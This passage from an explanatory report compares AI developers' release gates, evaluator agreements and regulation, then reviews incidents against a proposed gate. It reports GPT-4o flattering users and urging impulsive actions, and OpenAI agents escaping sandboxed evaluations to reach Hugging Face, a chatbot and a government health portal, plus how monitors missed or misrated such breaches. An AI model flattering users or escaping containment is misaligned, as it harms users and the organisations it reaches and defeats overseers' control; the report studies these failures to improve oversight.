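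On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations, which thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, describes in detail:

| Organisation | What it will examine | Limits |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against OpenAI, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run | Narrower than the broad survey METR had proposed |
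| Transluce | The quality and coverage of alignment tests | Six weeks, with no publication of results on internal-only models |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

Apollo's terms give it some protection against pressure. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, but may not request a removal simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can also explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. Access to unreleased models and training records should also let these teams find problems that outsiders would miss.

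The agreements still fall short of what Altman promised. The evaluators can't read OpenAI's Slack messages and can speak to only some of its staff. As thezvi points out, none of the four projects checks whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments, which was the main purpose of embedding evaluators. Three safety researchers OpenAI had recently dismissed also criticised the terms. Transluce's planned follow-up in early 2027 should come closer to Altman's promise, because it will cover how test results inform release decisions. None of the terms described gives an evaluator the power to stop a release.

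### The five requirements at each developer

In this table, "publicly described" means that the developer presents that kind of check as part of its release decisions:

| Requirement | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model-checked design | No public description found | No public description found | No public description found |
| Policy tests | Publicly described | Publicly described | Publicly described |
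| Conformance | No public description found | No public description found | No public description found |
| Signed artifacts | No public description found | No public description found | Partly described |
| Independent approval | Partly described | Partly described | Partly described |

None of the approval procedures above requires model checking or trace conformance for release. OpenAI comes closest to conformance, since it monitors every internal deployment that uses tools and wants tamper-proof records of agents' actions, but its monitor looks for suspicious behaviour and doesn't compare those actions with a specification. Google DeepMind gets "partly described" for signatures because its parent company's deployment gate, Binary Authorization for Borg, requires signed build records for code. OpenAI describes encrypting its weights and restricting access to them, which protects against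 theft but doesn't show that the released files are the ones it tested.

These developers' policy tests mostly measure what a model can do and how it behaves. They don't include exact tests of written rules, such as the $100.01 refund test. Each company has described reviewers or decision-makers beyond the training team, but none has described a rule that bars everyone who worked on a release from approving it.

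A developer may have release controls that it hasn't disclosed. For example, it may sign every file it deploys without saying so, and publishing some details of its security could help attackers. But customers and regulators can't rely on a check they don't know exists.

### Laws, audits and a standards body

California's frontier AI law, SB 53, relies heavily on disclosure. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) explains that companies design their own risk practices and publish the evidence, and government bodies can verify their claims. The law doesn't require a company to get the state's permission before a release, but it lets the state hold the company to what it has published. OpenAI's governance framework is partly a response to this law.

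New York and Illinois have adopted similar frameworks, and Illinois also requires audits. An audit could reveal that a developer released a model without running tests its own policy requires. But unless the audit is required before release, customers may have used the model for months by then.

Six technology companies, including all three developers or their parent companies, signed a voluntary White House accord on 29 September. According to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026), they agreed to internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. OpenAI says its agreements with the four evaluators fulfil its commitments under the accord.

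The US government has also influenced releases more directly. Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done*, a June 2026 opinion piece by a former White House staff member, argues that a supposedly voluntary testing programme had become a system of advance approval. The administration had revoked public access to Anthropic's Fable model, and OpenAI had limited GPT-5.6 to a small group of US companies, apparently at the government's request. The piece says that nobody, including the administration, knew what a developer had to show to get approval. The government can still block a dangerous model under such a system, but developers can't prepare the evidence for approval without knowing what is required.

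Two proposals in Congress could clarify the conditions for release. InfoCom's *OpenAI, Anthropic και DeepMind συνεργάζονται για την ασφάλεια της AI* (2026) reports that the FRONTIER Act would require developers to submit new models to independent evaluators. A separate Senate bill, still in preparation in September, would let the commerce secretary have new models tested before release. Testing under either bill would serve as a release gate only if someone could block a model that failed.

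Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to set up their own standards body by early 2027, tentatively called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, had suggested modelling such a body on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which oversees US brokerage firms. The new body could apply the same tests to all developers, but the companies being tested would help write the rules. Aidan Gomez, who runs the smaller AI company Cohere, warns that the leading developers could use such rules to protect their position. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology says outside evaluation will change what companies do only if they are required to fix the problems it finds and responsibilities are clear.

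OpenAI has proposed that developers prove their safeguards are adequate each time a model is about to cross a set capability limit. The limits would be based partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) notes that perplexity values are hard to compare between companies and that outsiders can't verify OpenAI's own figures. The proposal doesn't specify who would enforce the limits.

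### A waiting period before internal use

Delaying only the public release can give a misleading picture of safety, because the developer may still be using the model to build the next one. AI Futures Notes' *Beware delaying public deployment* warns against such delays unless the developer also delays development and internal use. Anthropic announced a partial answer on 30 November. For 14 days after it trains a model that advances the frontier, it won't use that model for research on future models.

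The wait would matter more if AI began to speed up its own development. If each new generation depended on the last, a 14-day wait would lengthen a 60-day cycle to 74 days, but it would triple a seven-day cycle to 21. The pledge doesn't cover other internal uses, and outsiders would need a way to tell when the 14 days began.

A separate proposal, posted on the forum LessWrong in November 2026, would have a developer file the digest of a checkpoint with an auditor, then wait a fixed number of days before using the checkpoint internally. A checkpoint is a saved copy of a model's weights at one point in training. The digest would identify the exact weights without revealing them, and the filing would mark the start of the wait.

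This would still need rules for which changes to a model restart the wait. Without them, a developer could file an early checkpoint, keep training during the wait, and then use a later, more capable one. But if every change restarted the wait, even a quantized copy of the same model would have to wait again. The auditor also couldn't tell from a digest whether the developer was secretly using a checkpoint it had never filed. Remote attestation of the developer's servers might reveal this, but only if it covered every server that could run the model.

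Safety testing is a form of internal use, so the rule would have to permit it during the wait. Someone would also need the power to extend the wait if the tests found a problem or weren't finished. Two weeks might be enough for automated tests, but Apollo's assessment of OpenAI will take four months.

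## Recorded failures compared with what the gate would catch

AI developers' accounts of past failures show where their release checks have failed. Six incidents between July 2024 and September 2026 offer a rough test of the shop's gate. Five happened at AI developers, and one happened at a security company that released a configuration file with weaker checks than it applied to its code.

Anyone who knows the cause of a failure can invent a test that would have caught it, so a fairer comparison gives more weight to general rules that a team could have adopted beforehand, such as testing configuration as thoroughly as code.

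### CrowdStrike's configuration file

CrowdStrike sells Falcon, security software that runs deep inside customers' computers and watches for attacks. The company's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) describes two ways of updating it. New versions of the program went through extensive automated and manual tests, then ran on CrowdStrike's own machines and those of early adopters before reaching everyone else. Customers could also choose to stay one or two versions behind. Configuration files, which tell the program what suspicious behaviour to look for, went out without a staged rollout after a lighter check by a program called the Content Validator.

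At 04:09 UTC on 19 July 2024, CrowdStrike released a configuration file that crashed Windows computers. It withdrew the file 78 minutes later. By then the file had affected 8.5 million devices, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *CrowdStrike Shares How a Rapid Response Content Update Caused Global Outage* (2024), and the outage disrupted airlines, banks and healthcare.

CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the July Windows crash to a fault that had been in the program since February. The definition of one type of detection rule listed 21 inputs, but the program supplied only 20. The tests missed this because every test rule accepted any value for the last input, so the program never had to read it. The same was true of the first four rules that CrowdStrike sent to customers. In July, one of the new rules required a particular value for that input. The validator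 was also written for 21 inputs, so it passed the file containing the rule. Windows crashed when the program tried to read the missing input.

The gate's conformance check could have caught this by comparing the number of inputs in the definition with the number in the code. CrowdStrike wrote such a check on the day of the crash, though it is easier to think of in hindsight. The gate could also have caught the fault by treating configuration as part of the release bundle, which means running the actual program with the actual file before release. The faulty file crashed computers the next time Windows produced the kind of event the file was meant to detect, so a test on a single machine would very probably have revealed the problem.

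CrowdStrike had good evidence about other files. It put each new version of the program through Microsoft's certification tests, using the configuration files current at the time. It had also stress-tested a different rule of this type in March. Under the gate's predicate, neither result would have counted for the July file.

The other requirements would have added little. A signature on the faulty file would have been valid, and a model checker given the 21-input definition would have missed the error. An approver would have seen the validator's pass, a successful stress test and four earlier releases without trouble. CrowdStrike's remedies included testing every new rule, rolling out configuration files in stages, and giving customers more control over when they receive them.

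### GPT-4o and a missing test

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, which then had about 500 million weekly users. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. By 27 April, OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and that night it edited the system prompt to reduce the harm. It then spent about 24 hours restoring the previous version.

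The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One trained the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened the main training signal, which had been limiting flattery.

OpenAI's automated tests of the combined model generally looked good before launch, and a small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, though they didn't identify flattery as the problem. OpenAI considered holding the update back because of the testers' doubts, but launched it because users had responded well.

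OpenAI's Model Spec, its published rules for model behavior, discouraged flattery, but none of the release tests measured it. A gate that requires at least one test for every written rule would have exposed this gap, even if nobody had foreseen this failure. The test would still have needed to be good enough to detect the change. A direct comparison of the old and new versions would probably have found the problem, since it was plain within two days of the launch.

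Running more of the existing tests would not have helped, and a larger user trial might only have made OpenAI more confident in a bad update. The trial measured how much users liked the answers, and flattery can raise that score. The new training signal also relied on users' ratings, so the trial was poorly suited to catching the fault those ratings had introduced.

A control owner responsible for the model's behaviour could have refused the release because of the testers' doubts. It's hard to say whether she would have, since the doubts were vague and the results were good. Model checking, conformance checks and signatures would not have caught the problem, because the system ran as designed and the files were the ones OpenAI meant to ship.

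OpenAI said it would add tests for flattery and sometimes offer volunteers an early trial. It also promised to block launches over behaviour problems such as deception, even when the only evidence is testers' impressions. Until then, it had mostly used its hallucination and deception tests as evaluations to track progress rather than as gates.

### The change to Grok's prompt

Early on 14 May 2025, someone changed the system prompt of xAI's Grok chatbot on the social network X. In answers on unrelated subjects, Grok then began bringing up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa, which journalists and courts have widely disputed. In one case, described in The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025), the user had asked about a baseball player's performance.

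In an explanation reproduced by VentureBeat, xAI said the change was unauthorised and someone had circumvented its review process for prompt changes. It promised to add further checks to stop employees from editing the prompt without review, have a team monitor Grok's answers around the clock, and publish its system prompts. It did not say who made the change or how they avoided the review. xAI had given a similar explanation in February, when a prompt change shielded Elon Musk and Donald Trump from criticism as sources of misinformation.

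xAI therefore had an approval rule, but the rule wasn't binding. If the production server had accepted only prompts on a signed list, and the author of a prompt couldn't sign it, an ordinary employee could not have made this change alone. An administrator who could switch off the signature check might still have managed it, and so might a manager who could order a reviewer to approve. Without knowing who was responsible, nobody can be more than moderately confident that the gate would have worked. Behavioural tests would probably have shown the off-topic answers, but whoever avoided the review could have avoided the tests too.

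Publishing a system prompt doesn't prove that the server uses it. In July 2025, Grok produced antisemitic posts, and xAI blamed a system prompt containing a line about not being afraid to offend people. Willison, a software developer who writes about language models, found that this line had never appeared in the published prompts, which xAI updated by hand. If the server had reported a digest of its current prompt, outsiders could have seen that it differed from the published one. That month, the *Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism* (2025) asked the company which of the checks promised in May it had put in place.

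Signing the prompt would also not block other ways of changing Grok's answers. The Decoder reported that Grok remained softer on Musk and Trump after xAI withdrew the February change, and suggested that the company might be using other controls.

### Three faults in serving Claude

The weights and the prompt can both be correct while the servers that run them are faulty. In August and early September 2025, three such faults degraded some of Claude's answers. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes them in unusual detail:

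| Fault | What went wrong | Check most likely to catch it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Routing | Some ordinary requests went to servers configured for very long texts | Comparing the routing log with a rule for which server should handle each request |
| Corrupted output | A misconfiguration occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions | A test for unexpected characters, which Anthropic has since added |
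| Word selection | New code exposed a compiler bug that sometimes discarded the most probable next word | Comparing the results with those of a slower, exact calculation |

Anthropic already used benchmarks, safety evaluations, spot checks by engineers and canary releases. It says these missed the faults partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes and partly because the evaluations were noisy. Privacy controls also limited engineers' access to the conversations that had gone wrong.

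The routing fault shows that an average score can miss a real problem. At first the fault affected about 0.8% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4, so even if all of them had failed, the model's score would have fallen by at most 0.8 percentage points. On a benchmark of 1,000 questions that the model answers correctly 80% of the time, chance alone typically moves the score by about 1.3 points. The share of misrouted requests later reached 16% in the worst hour, after a routine change to how Anthropic spread traffic across its servers. About 30% of people using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had at least one message sent to the wrong kind of server.

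A conformance check can find this fault from a single misrouted request, as long as the log records each request's length and the server that handled it. A team could also write the rule in advance. But staging might not reproduce how production traffic moves between servers, so the check might have worked only as a production monitor.

The compiler bug would have been much harder to catch because it appeared only with certain combinations of settings and could come and go depending on whether engineers had turned on debugging tools. A workaround from December 2024 had accidentally hidden it, and engineers removed the workaround because they believed they had fixed the underlying problem. Comparing results with an exact calculation would have revealed the bug only if the tests used one of those combinations.

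Signatures would not have helped with any of the three faults, and an approver would have seen good benchmark results. Anthropic switched to the exact calculation, developed more sensitive evaluations, and said it would run quality tests continuously on production systems. In April 2026 it reported further faults in Claude Code, including one line in a system prompt that lowered a test score by 3%, according to ice-ice-bear's *Anthropic's April 23 Postmortem* (2026).

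### Agents that reached outside systems before release

The two incidents at OpenAI in 2026 happened before any release. In July, agents in an internal cybersecurity evaluation got past the restrictions that isolated them from the internet and gained access to Hugging Face systems. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says that the company had concentrated its monitoring on internal deployments and frontier training runs, and had not monitored every run that used tools.

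A gate at public release could not have prevented the Hugging Face breach, because the agents caused it during a test before release. OpenAI's rule about safeguards during development applies only at the Critical level, so it probably didn't cover the July evaluation. Astra, which OpenAI said in August might have reached that level, was not involved in the attack.

The relevant gate here comes before a training run or an evaluation starts, and it needs different evidence. The team could try forbidden connections from inside the isolated environment, as the shop's script tries forbidden refunds, and confirm that they all fail. The gate could also require monitoring of the run and approval from someone who is responsible for containment and isn't waiting for the results. The monitoring requirement is simple to check and would by itself have exposed one of July's two weaknesses.

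Testing the isolation is less certain to work. After the July incident, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment, while it strengthened its research environments and attacked them to look for weaknesses. It also extended monitoring to all reinforcement learning and evaluations with tools for models above a set capability. On 20 September, a model in training still found a gap in its network restrictions and reached a public chatbot.

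### How quickly people stopped the September run

The expanded monitoring did detect the September breach. Business Today and NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work* give the main times:

| Event | Time |
| --- | --- |
| Monitoring system raises an alert | Within 15 minutes of the breach |
| A person begins to review it | 3 minutes later |
| Staff stop the run by hand | About 2.5 hours after the breach |

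OpenAI had expected the run to stop automatically. When it didn't, staff were unsure whether to stop it themselves. In August, OpenAI had said that staff should pause an activity if they couldn't show within 30 minutes that a top-priority alert was false. If this alert had that priority, they missed the deadline by well over an hour.

OpenAI then halted training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days, IT之家 reports. Training resumed on 1 October with the models cut off from the internet, according to The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*. OpenAI also added two independent blocks, either of which should prevent the same kind of breach, and decided not to resume training the model involved.

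The Control Room, OpenAI's emergency stop for research models, removes one cause of the delay, but it would save little time if people again spent two hours deciding whether to use it. Raj (2026), in *Stopped in 35 secs*, explains that the Control Room blocks all requests for model output if it breaks down. The shop's gate should share this feature. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* notes that OpenAI has not published independent test results for the system or said how often false alarms stop a run.

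OpenAI also replayed the records of the July incident through its new monitoring system. The system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped their isolated environment, more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. Even if staff had taken 2.5 hours to act, as they did in September, they would have acted more than 27 hours before the breach.

The replay result is encouraging, but OpenAI built the expanded system after July, partly in response to what happened then, so it should do better on those records than on an unfamiliar attack. The replay also doesn't measure how many false alarms the system would raise in an ordinary week. In September the alert came after the model had reached the outside service, so monitoring could limit the harm but not prevent the breach.

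Later checks also found weaknesses in the monitoring. Mediafax's *OpenAI suspendă activitățile de antrenare ale celor mai avansate modele AI* reports that agents had reached outside services on other occasions, and that the system had rated some of these less severely than OpenAI expected. Some alerts had led to the wrong conclusion because, when an agent didn't get the information it was looking for, OpenAI's process treated this as a sign that it had failed to get out, even though its requests had left the isolated environment. The monitoring also adds roughly 20% to the computing needed to produce the output it covers.

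### Hindsight and the failures that become public

People who know how a decision turned out tend to think the result was easier to foresee than it was. This hindsight bias affects the GPT-4o case most. OpenAI wrote that, looking back, its testers had been "hinting at something important". To judge whether OpenAI should have listened to them, we would need to know how often testers had similar doubts about updates that turned out well. Suppose testers doubt half of all updates, and one update in 20 is bad. A rule that blocked every update they doubted would block about ten of every 20 updates and catch at most one bad one.

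A fairer test would give reviewers the pre-release evidence for a mix of good and bad releases, hide the outcomes, and ask which releases they would block. The companies' public accounts don't contain enough detail for this. They are also self-reported, and xAI's leaves out the facts that matter most.

The cases aren't a random sample of failures either. They became public because millions of people noticed them or because they affected another organisation. Faults that a gate stops or that nobody notices rarely make the news. OpenAI's review also found that an agent had gained unauthorised access to an Australian government health portal on 18 June. The company didn't discover this until 11 August, almost eight weeks later. It has since notified dozens of organisations about agents that bypassed their security controls or had other unwanted effects on their systems. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls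 AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* adds that Anthropic and Meta have disclosed incidents in which their models accessed real organisations during evaluations.

Six selected cases can't show what share of failures the gate would prevent, or how many good releases it would delay. They are also a poor test of model checking, because when a model checker exposes a design flaw before release, there is no public failure to count. Model checking would probably have stopped none of the six.

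In the table below, "probably" means a general rule adopted beforehand would likely have stopped the failure. "Possibly" means the result depends on a well-chosen test or on facts that aren't public. The last two rows assume a gate before the evaluation or training run. With a gate only at public release, every entry in them would be "unlikely".

| Case | Model-checked design | Policy tests | Conformance | Signed artifacts | Independent approval | Confidence in these judgments |
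| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CrowdStrike, July 2024 | Unlikely | Unlikely | Probably | Unlikely | Unlikely | High, because the file crashed the program so reliably |
| GPT-4o, April 2025 | Unlikely | Probably | Unlikely | Unlikely | Possibly | Moderate, because the missing test might have been a weak one |
| Grok, May 2025 | Unlikely | Possibly | Unlikely | Probably | Probably, if binding | Moderate, because xAI hasn't said who made the change or how |
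| Claude routing, August 2025 | Unlikely | Unlikely | Probably | Unlikely | Unlikely | Moderate, because staging might not have reproduced the fault |
| Claude corrupted output, August 2025 | Unlikely | Possibly | Unlikely | Unlikely | Unlikely | Moderate, because the test is simple but the fault was occasional |
| Claude word selection, August 2025 | Unlikely | Unlikely | Possibly | Unlikely | Unlikely | Low, because the bug appeared only with certain settings |
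| OpenAI evaluation, July 2026 | Unlikely | Unlikely | Possibly | Unlikely | Possibly | Low, because nobody knows whether a test would have found the weakness |
| OpenAI training run, September 2026 | Unlikely | Unlikely | Possibly | Unlikely | Unlikely | Low, because weeks of security work had missed the gap |
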